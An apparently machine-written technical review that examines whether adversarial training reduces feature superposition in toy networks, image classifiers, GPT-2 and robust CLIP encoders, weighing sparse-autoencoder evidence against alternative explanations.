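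The experimenters can control superposition by changing how rarely each feature occurs, since overlap between rare features causes less error. They measure it in features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/m$, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared weights and $m$ is the number of dimensions in $h$. The sum roughly counts the represented features, because the column of $W$ for a represented feature has a norm of about 1 and the column for an ignored feature has a norm close to 0.

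Elhage and colleagues limited perturbations to 10% of the average input's $\ell_2$ norm. Gradient-based attacks worked badly on very sparse inputs because ReLU outputs stuck at zero pass back no gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from $W^{\top}W$ and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

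The geometry suggests why superposition makes the network vulnerable. When $n$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared length of the gradient for one readout is $n/m$, which is 1.5 in the three-feature example. More training data wouldn't remove this vulnerability, because superposition is the best solution for this network even with unlimited sparse data.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and an ordinary gradient attack. They trained 30 networks, varying the probability that a feature is present from 1.0 down to 0.1. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. They don't explain the dip, but it is possibly because each feature then overlaps only with its partner. That overlap is negative, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so the partner can't falsely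 switch the feature on.

Changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that any distortion should work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack.

### Adversarial training in the toy network

Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment, changing robustness and measuring superposition. They trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the robust networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack. They also compared one robust network closely with one standard network, and found that the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust one. Attacks on the standard network activated many interfering features at once, while attacks on the robust network activated only about as many as clean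 inputs did.

Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition took attacks of 80% of the input's length, which would not count as small perturbations.

The robust networks of Gorton and Lewis were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. They conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others. A simpler possibility is that adversarial training shrank the weights. If every column of $W$ shrank from length 1 to 0.7, the number of features per dimension and all the overlaps in $W^{\top}W$ would roughly halve, although the network would still represent the same features at the same angles. Adversarial training does shrink gradients, so some of the measured fall in superposition could be shrinkage of this kind. (Gorton and Lewis also found indirect signs of reduced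 superposition in the image classifier ResNet-18.)

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which they could calculate the true answer even after an attack. Each input contains pieces of evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class has the most total evidence. The network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ into $m$ dimensions and then scores each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true answer.

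For an $\ell_2$ budget, the perturbation that most favours class $t$ over class $s$ is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

The network learns to write and read the evidence for a class along nearly the same direction. The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$, including ones that seem irrelevant. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two class scores is exactly this formula.

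Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. The table shows the percentage of inputs classified correctly under attack.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

With one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, so the few errors at that ratio in the table probably have other causes. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as expected if attacks work through overlap.

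The same geometry helps to explain why an attack on one network often works on another. If the second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's, with rotation $Q$, its best attack is

$$(QW_e)^{\top}Q(w_t-w_s)=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

which is the same perturbation. Networks trained on unrelated features arranged them differently from one random start to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Some features occurred in pairs in a second dataset, and 33% transferred. In a third, correlations among all the classes forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred.

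An independent replication reproduced the match with the formula, the decline in robustness and the pattern of transfer. Some of its accuracies under attack differed from the originals by more than 15 points, partly because of longer training and stronger attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The function $x_1+50x_2$ from the smoothing argument shows why it isn't necessary. Its two inputs don't have to overlap, yet a small change to $x_2$ greatly changes its single output.

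### Non-robust features

The input $x_2$ in that function is an example of a non-robust feature, an idea from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For a task with two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

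$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Standard training uses it because it helps accuracy, but adversarial training avoids it because an attacker can reverse its correlation with the correct label.

To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

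1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image very slightly until a standard classifier calls it a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint perturbations must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real images.

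Gorton and Lewis explain this result differently. They think a perturbation towards "cat" is a mixture of genuine features that interfere with "cat", and that the new classifier learns from those features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to patterns in the data that are fragile in any network. Stevinson and colleagues instead think the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

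Non-robust features could also explain aligned gradients without any superposition. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple problem with two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions. They prove that robust training can reduce the largest possible angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the class averages. Training does this by making the classifier rely less on directions that an attacker can exploit with small perturbations. Features in this setting do not have to share dimensions.

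Later work has complicated the division into robust and non-robust features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained a classifier on seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. It got 21 to 23% right on most versions of the CIFAR-10 test, when it should have done no better than chance. Accuracy was only 11 to 14% in a stricter control with fixed wrong labels. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, adversarial training may discard some content that people would find meaningful.

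Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features are useful in general. They trained encoders on images containing only robust or only non-robust features and compared the accuracy with that from ordinary images. With labels, non-robust features from Tiny-ImageNet gave 65% of the ordinary accuracy. With contrastive training, which compares altered copies of images and uses no labels, non-robust features gave 7% and robust features gave 78%. CLIP's original training is also contrastive, although it compares images with texts. CLIP may therefore use different non-robust features from those that researchers extracted from classifiers.

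Non-robust features may not explain every attack either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples that don't directly exploit any feature of the data "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for this possibility.

### Which features the robust network drops

Elimadi (2026) combined the two ideas in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. On this account, adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, so fewer features have to fit into the same space and superposition decreases.

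Elimadi used the toy network of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its column of $W$ had a length below 0.01. This separates dropped features from those whose weights only shrank. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears consistently there. Both kinds of network drop most features at 0.70 and below, while both keep all of them at 0.98 and above.

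In a second experiment, Elimadi decided in advance which features were robust, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but the data made the outcome very likely. At a sparsity of 0.80, the attack budget is an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.3, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could erase or fake around 40 weak features at once, so representing them would have helped the network little, whatever their directions.

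Elimadi also reports that robust networks tend to keep features in opposite pairs, because each kept feature's overlaps with all the others add up to nearly −1, the value for a single opposite partner. But the three directions at 120 degrees also give $-0.5-0.5=-1$, as does any set of equally long directions that sum to zero. The measurement therefore shows that the kept directions are balanced, but not that they form pairs. The high overlaps reported for dropped features are also hard to interpret, because Elimadi rescaled the columns before comparing them, and the direction of a column that is nearly zero means little.

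### A network that is cleaner because it represents less

In Elimadi's second experiment, the standard network at a sparsity of 0.90 represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, or 5 per dimension. The robust network represented 30, or 1.5 per dimension, the same ratio as in the three-feature example. It still had superposition, but the readout of a remaining feature no longer contained traces of the 70 dropped features. Training had reduced interference by removing most of the features rather than by separating all 100.

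Keeping them all apart would be impossible in 20 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected robust networks to perform worse, because giving up superposition means representing fewer features. Robust CLIP's lower accuracy on flower species would fit this explanation, although smoothing predicts it too.

If this account is right, robust training would make an encoder's neurons more legible but also remove some of its abilities. Someone studying a robust encoder to learn how standard CLIP tells two flowers apart might find that the relevant features were gone. The same could happen with medical images, where useful non-robust features are common according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). But dropping a feature can also help. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust classifiers beat standard ones, and argues that non-robust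 features misled the standard classifiers.

The dropped-features account also links the two explanations. Elimadi's weak features, like $x_2$ in the smoothing argument, vary little in the data, so a network that has to limit its sensitivity drops them first. Superposition then falls because of smoothing, and the reduced overlap may do little to make the gradients more legible. One could separate the two effects by giving a standard network enough dimensions for all its features. If its gradients became legible without adversarial training, overlap would be an independent cause of illegible gradients.

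### From toy inputs to photographs

In these toy networks the inputs are the features themselves, so the experimenters know every feature and can measure every overlap. CLIP's inputs are pixels, many layers separate them from anything like "cat", and nobody has a complete list of its features. The toy results can show how many patterns a gradient mixes together, but not that a single unmixed pattern would look like a cat to a person. None of these experiments measured whether gradients were legible.

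The evidence about single neurons is also indirect. In the simplest toy network, one can rotate the hidden layer and then undo the rotation without changing any output, so individual neurons have no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied a variant with ReLU on the hidden layer, ten features and five neurons. Its neurons each represented a single feature when features were common, but were all polysemantic when features were rare. This links polysemantic neurons to superposition, but the experiment did not involve adversarial training. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training can even increase the number of features in small trained networks.

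Stevinson and colleagues came closest to natural images with vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They placed a narrow layer before the final classifier and varied its width. When the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the correlation fell to 0.16.

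Yet the wider layer hardly made the network more robust. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 11.5% with 2 dimensions and 13.8% with 10, although clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that low capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability. The figures also show that removing most of the overlap between classes at the last layer leaves the network almost as vulnerable. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers, where the features have no labels, or from something else.

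## Whether adversarial training reduces superposition in trained networks

Measuring superposition directly requires a complete list of a network's features, which exists for toy networks but not for trained ones. Finding more features than neurons in a layer would establish superposition there, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that no one has yet independently justified a non-trivial set of features for any trained network.

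Researchers estimate superposition using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which represent a layer's activations with a few entries from a large dictionary. Three studies have used SAEs to compare standard and adversarially trained networks, and a fourth examined fine-tuning on blurred and noisy images. None of the four included CLIP.

### Two ways to estimate superposition

Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to gauge superposition. Their main SAEs use a TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so every network has the same number of active dictionary entries. They expect the error to rise with superposition because a layer of a given width then has more features for the dictionary to cover, and more of them are active on a typical image. They also expect the SAE to sometimes mistake one strong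 feature for another, or miss a weak one, where feature directions overlap heavily.

Suppose three features at right angles are active, each with strength 1, and $k$ is 2. The SAE has to leave one out, so its squared error is a third of the activation's squared length. If adversarial training made the network drop one of the three features, the error would fall to zero.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues estimate the number of features instead. If $a_{is}$ is the activation of SAE entry $i$ on input $s$, they compute

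$$p_i=\frac{\sum_s|a_{is}|}{\sum_j\sum_s|a_{js}|},\qquad F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac FN.$$

$p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of the total activation, $F$ is the effective number of features and $N$ is the number of neurons. Four entries with equal shares give $F=4$. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $F \approx 2.6$, because weak entries count for less. By this definition, a layer is in superposition when $\psi$ exceeds 1.

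Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. Calculated from SAE activations alone, it correlated at 0.94 with the superposition visible in the networks' weights. But the count depends on the SAE. With a very weak sparsity penalty, it kept growing as the dictionary grew, because the SAE split single features into finer ones. Bereska and colleagues therefore advise comparing networks only under identical SAE settings and not reading $F$ as a literal count.

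$F$ also doesn't measure how polysemantic the neurons are. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered $F$ by up to half, although earlier work had found that it makes neurons more polysemantic. $F$ may fall because dropout spreads each feature over several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.

### Different results in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet classifiers with the ResNet-18 architecture, one standard and three adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the network's four stages, with $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32. At equal $k$, the more robust networks consistently had lower reconstruction error. (The paper says these outputs have 256 to 2,048 channels. Those are the widths of a ResNet-50, while a ResNet-18 has 64 to 512, so one of the two details must be wrong.)

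They also found that attacks activate more SAE entries. In the last stage, clean images activated an average of 126 entries, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. One would expect this if attacks work by activating many overlapping features at once. But an SAE may need more entries for any unusual input, so a test with random noise of the same size would help show how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

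Bereska and colleagues did not find a uniform reduction. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training of several strengths. The effect depended on how hard the task was and how large the network was:

- With two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, in some cases to double. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%, particularly in early layers.
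- Single-layer networks with only 8 neurons or filters lost features whatever the number of classes. Those with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained features, even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers ended up with as many as four times the original number. The late increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when capacity is scarce. This could explain the result of Gorton and Lewis, since ResNet-18 is a small network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. But the two studies used different proxies for superposition, and neither applied the other's, so the proxies may give different results even on the same network.

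The increases are weaker evidence against the superposition explanation than they appear. Bereska and colleagues report them relative to the standard network, so a doubling could mean that a wide layer went from 0.2 to 0.4 effective features per neuron, neither of which counts as superposition by their definition. Such increases are most likely in large networks with easy tasks, where they found the clearest increases. They also pooled clean and attacked images when estimating the trends. If attacked images activate more entries, as Gorton and Lewis found, pooling would push the trends upwards.

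### Fine-tuned transformers

The robust classifiers in both studies were adversarially trained from the start. CLIP's image encoder becomes robust through fine-tuning, so studies of fine-tuned networks are a closer comparison in that respect.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier, ViT-B/16, on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the blur and noise were not optimised to fool the model. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but had little or no effect on accuracy on noisy ones.

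They then trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer and measured the cosine similarity between the SAE activations for a photograph and for its blurred copy. The distribution of similarities was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. This result provides little evidence about superposition, because a network could lose half of its features without changing how similar its activations are for clean and blurred images. The study does show that fine-tuning can improve accuracy on damaged images by ten points with hardly any change in this similarity.

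The best-controlled comparison is in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), which used the language model GPT-2 Small. The standard and robust versions started from the same published weights and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. For the robust versions, a ten-step PGD attack perturbed the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, during training. This attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust version, compared with 1.64 in the standard version.

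The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" with the right name, here "Anna". The standard and robust versions were almost equally accurate (99.6% and 99.4%), so differences between them are unlikely to reflect a lost ability. Elimadi trained three SAEs for each version, with an average of 32 active entries per token. The mean squared error was 1.160 for the standard version and 1.129 for the robust one, which is 2.65% lower. The number of different SAE entries active at the relevant words was 26% lower in the robust version, at 1,196 compared with 1,612. On a second task, choosing a later year, it was 36% lower, but the robust version was clearly worse at that task, so the lower number there could reflect a weaker ability.

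Elimadi also trained five other robust versions, using three attack sizes and two weightings of the attacked text. The number of active entries fell steadily as robustness increased, but the SAE error did not fall steadily. At each attack size, giving more weight to attacked text made the model more robust and slightly raised the error, for example from 1.132 to 1.143 at the smallest size. All six robust versions still had a lower error than the standard version.

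Elimadi then tested whether the computation itself had become simpler. A circuit is a subset of the connections between a model's components that reproduces its behaviour on a task. To test one, Elimadi kept the chosen connections at their normal values and gave all the others the values from a prompt with the names swapped. If $Y$ is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, then

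$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{Y_{\text{circuit}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}.$$

The table gives the smallest tested number of connections, out of 32,491, that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Connections, standard version | Connections, robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
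| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust version needs fewer connections only at faithfulness levels of 90% and above. The eightfold difference at 95% depends on counting the smallest circuit that reaches that level. The robust version's faithfulness was 0.97 with 2,000 connections, but it fell to 0.92 with 4,000 before rising to 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust version would need 8,000 connections and the standard one 16,000, a twofold difference.

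The difference at 90% is more reliable. It also appeared in a second pair of models trained on different text, and the other robust versions that passed Elimadi's checks needed at most 2,000 connections. But the standard version's faithfulness rises only from 0.87 to 0.91 between 1,000 and 8,000 connections, so a small difference in faithfulness can look like a large difference in circuit size. A model whose representation is easier for an SAE to reconstruct therefore doesn't necessarily have a much simpler computation.

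### What else could lower the error

Gorton and Lewis write that reduced superposition is their only hypothesis for why robust networks have lower SAE error. Another possible explanation is a change in the activation spectrum. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much a layer's activations vary along them. The variance along the $i$-th direction often falls roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, and a larger $\alpha$ means a steeper spectrum.

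Suppose that a layer with 512 dimensions has Gaussian activations with such a spectrum, so that it contains no sparse features at all. An SAE with $k=32$ can still record the position along the 32 most variable directions, using a pair of opposite dictionary entries for each. The share of the variance that this SAE misses is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=33}^{512}i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{i=1}^{512}i^{-\alpha}},$$

which is 57% for $\alpha=0.8$ and 49% for $\alpha=0.9$. A slightly steeper spectrum thus lowers the error by about a seventh, with no superposition in either case.

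In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The robust versions had slightly steeper spectra (larger $\alpha$) across their layers. Kong and colleagues link a flatter spectrum to encoding fine detail, and found that the standard networks had more neurons tuned to it. Smoothing should reduce the response to fine detail, so it could lower SAE error just by steepening the spectrum.

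The same applies to GPT-2. At the layer where Elimadi trained the SAEs, $\alpha$ was 0.807 for the standard version and 0.838 for the most robust one. Elimadi treats this as evidence that the robust representation is simpler, independent of any SAE. But the higher $\alpha$ could also explain the lower error without any change in superposition. If the whole spectrum followed a power law, this change in $\alpha$ would reduce the missed share by about 4%, more than the observed 2.65%. This estimate is rough because a few directions in GPT-2 dominate the variance. A better test would be to train SAEs on Gaussian data with the same covariance as each version's activations. If the difference in error were just as large on the Gaussian data, sparse features would not be needed to explain the difference.

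Random networks are another useful baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often achieved reconstruction scores similar to those for trained transformers. Low reconstruction error alone is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found features the network learned.

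The scale of the activations also affects the squared error, since halving every activation reduces the error to a quarter. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations to limit this problem. Elimadi's robust version had a lower error with and without rescaling, but the reduction was about 12% when every activation vector had the same length and only 2.65% on the original scale.

Scale affects the effective number of features through the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which Bereska and colleagues set to 0.1 for every network. If a layer's activations $v$ and the SAE's entries $a$ are all multiplied by $c$, the SAE's loss becomes

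$$\|cv-c\hat v\|_2^2+\lambda\|ca\|_1=c^2\Big(\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\|a\|_1\Big).$$

Halving the activations has the same effect as doubling the sparsity penalty, which tends to lower the feature count. Bereska and colleagues list no rescaling among their SAE settings, so some of the increases and decreases they report could come from layers whose activations grew or shrank during adversarial training.

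Adversarial training may also leave less information for the SAE to reconstruct. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* that training against small perturbations penalises the largest eigenvalue of the representation's Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the representation responds to changes in the input. They argue that robust networks effectively use less information about an image, even though an optimiser can still reconstruct the image from their activations.

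A network that uses less information could be representing fewer features, in which case superposition would have fallen, or it could be representing the same features more weakly. In the example with three active features, reducing the strength of one from 1 to 0.1 lowers the SAE's error from a third to about half a percent, even though the network still represents all three features in the same directions.

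Comparing individual features is harder, because SAEs trained on the same activations can find different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and those that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more than those trained with a sparsity penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear across SAEs contribute most to reconstruction. The unstable features often reflect a group of directions that each SAE divides up differently.

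Total error can therefore be stable even when many individual features are not, which fits the small variation among Elimadi's three SAEs for each version. But a feature may appear in the SAE for a standard network and not in the SAE for a robust one because of the random start. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same network from different random starts would show how many such differences to expect by chance.

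### How far the results apply to CLIP

The capacity account of Bereska and colleagues gives no clear prediction for CLIP. CLIP's image encoders are much larger than the classifiers in their study, which favours an increase in features, but they also have to represent far more varied content, which favours a decrease. The fine-tuning method could also matter, because TeCoA only trains the encoder to separate a fixed list of class names, while FARE and AFT train it to preserve the whole embedding.

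Bereska and colleagues also used perturbation budgets of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about 19 times the 4/255 commonly used for CLIP. In some of their three-class tasks, a budget of 0.1 increased the number of features and 0.3 reduced it, so even the direction of the effect may differ in CLIP.

Because CLIP is trained contrastively, it may rely on different non-robust features from a classifier, so adversarial training might also remove different ones. Like CLIP, GPT-2 was first trained without class labels and then made robust with a short period of further training. It may therefore be a better guide than the robust ResNets to the size of the change in CLIP, although it processes text and the attacks on it alter embeddings instead of pixels.

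If FARE's loss fell to zero, the encoder would be robust, but its embeddings of clean images would be identical to those of standard CLIP. An SAE trained on these embeddings would find the same features with the same overlaps, so neither proxy would change. In practice, FARE moves these embeddings, but much less than TeCoA does. FARE therefore has limited room to change superposition in the final embedding, so any large reduction would probably have to occur in earlier layers.

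LLaVA provides indirect evidence about the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, because it uses patch vectors from that layer. It still worked fairly well when Schlarmann and colleagues gave it a FARE encoder without retraining anything else, so the feature directions it relies on cannot have moved very far. If superposition did decrease in that layer, it is more likely because some features weakened or disappeared than because all the feature directions moved apart.

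More neurons match single words after AFT, but this does not establish whether AFT reduces superposition either. Polysemanticity and the effective number of features can change in opposite directions, as they apparently do under dropout.

A direct comparison should be feasible, because *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) has already used an SAE with 49,152 entries on standard CLIP. Since robust CLIP starts from standard CLIP's weights, researchers could also train a crosscoder, which uses one dictionary for both networks. Bereska and colleagues propose this kind of joint training for standard and robust networks. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the basic method, the crosscoder averages the two networks' encodings of an input and keeps the largest entries:

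$$z=\mathrm{BatchTopK}\Big(\tfrac12\big(W_e^{\text{std}}v^{\text{std}}+W_e^{\text{rob}}v^{\text{rob}}\big)\Big).$$

It then reconstructs each network's activations from $z$ with a separate decoder. If an entry had a long decoder vector for standard CLIP and a near-zero one for robust CLIP, fine-tuning would probably have removed that feature. For entries that both networks use, researchers could compare the angles between decoder vectors before and after fine-tuning. Wider angles in robust CLIP would suggest that adversarial training had separated the features. Unchanged angles, together with missing entries, would suggest that it had only reduced the number of features.
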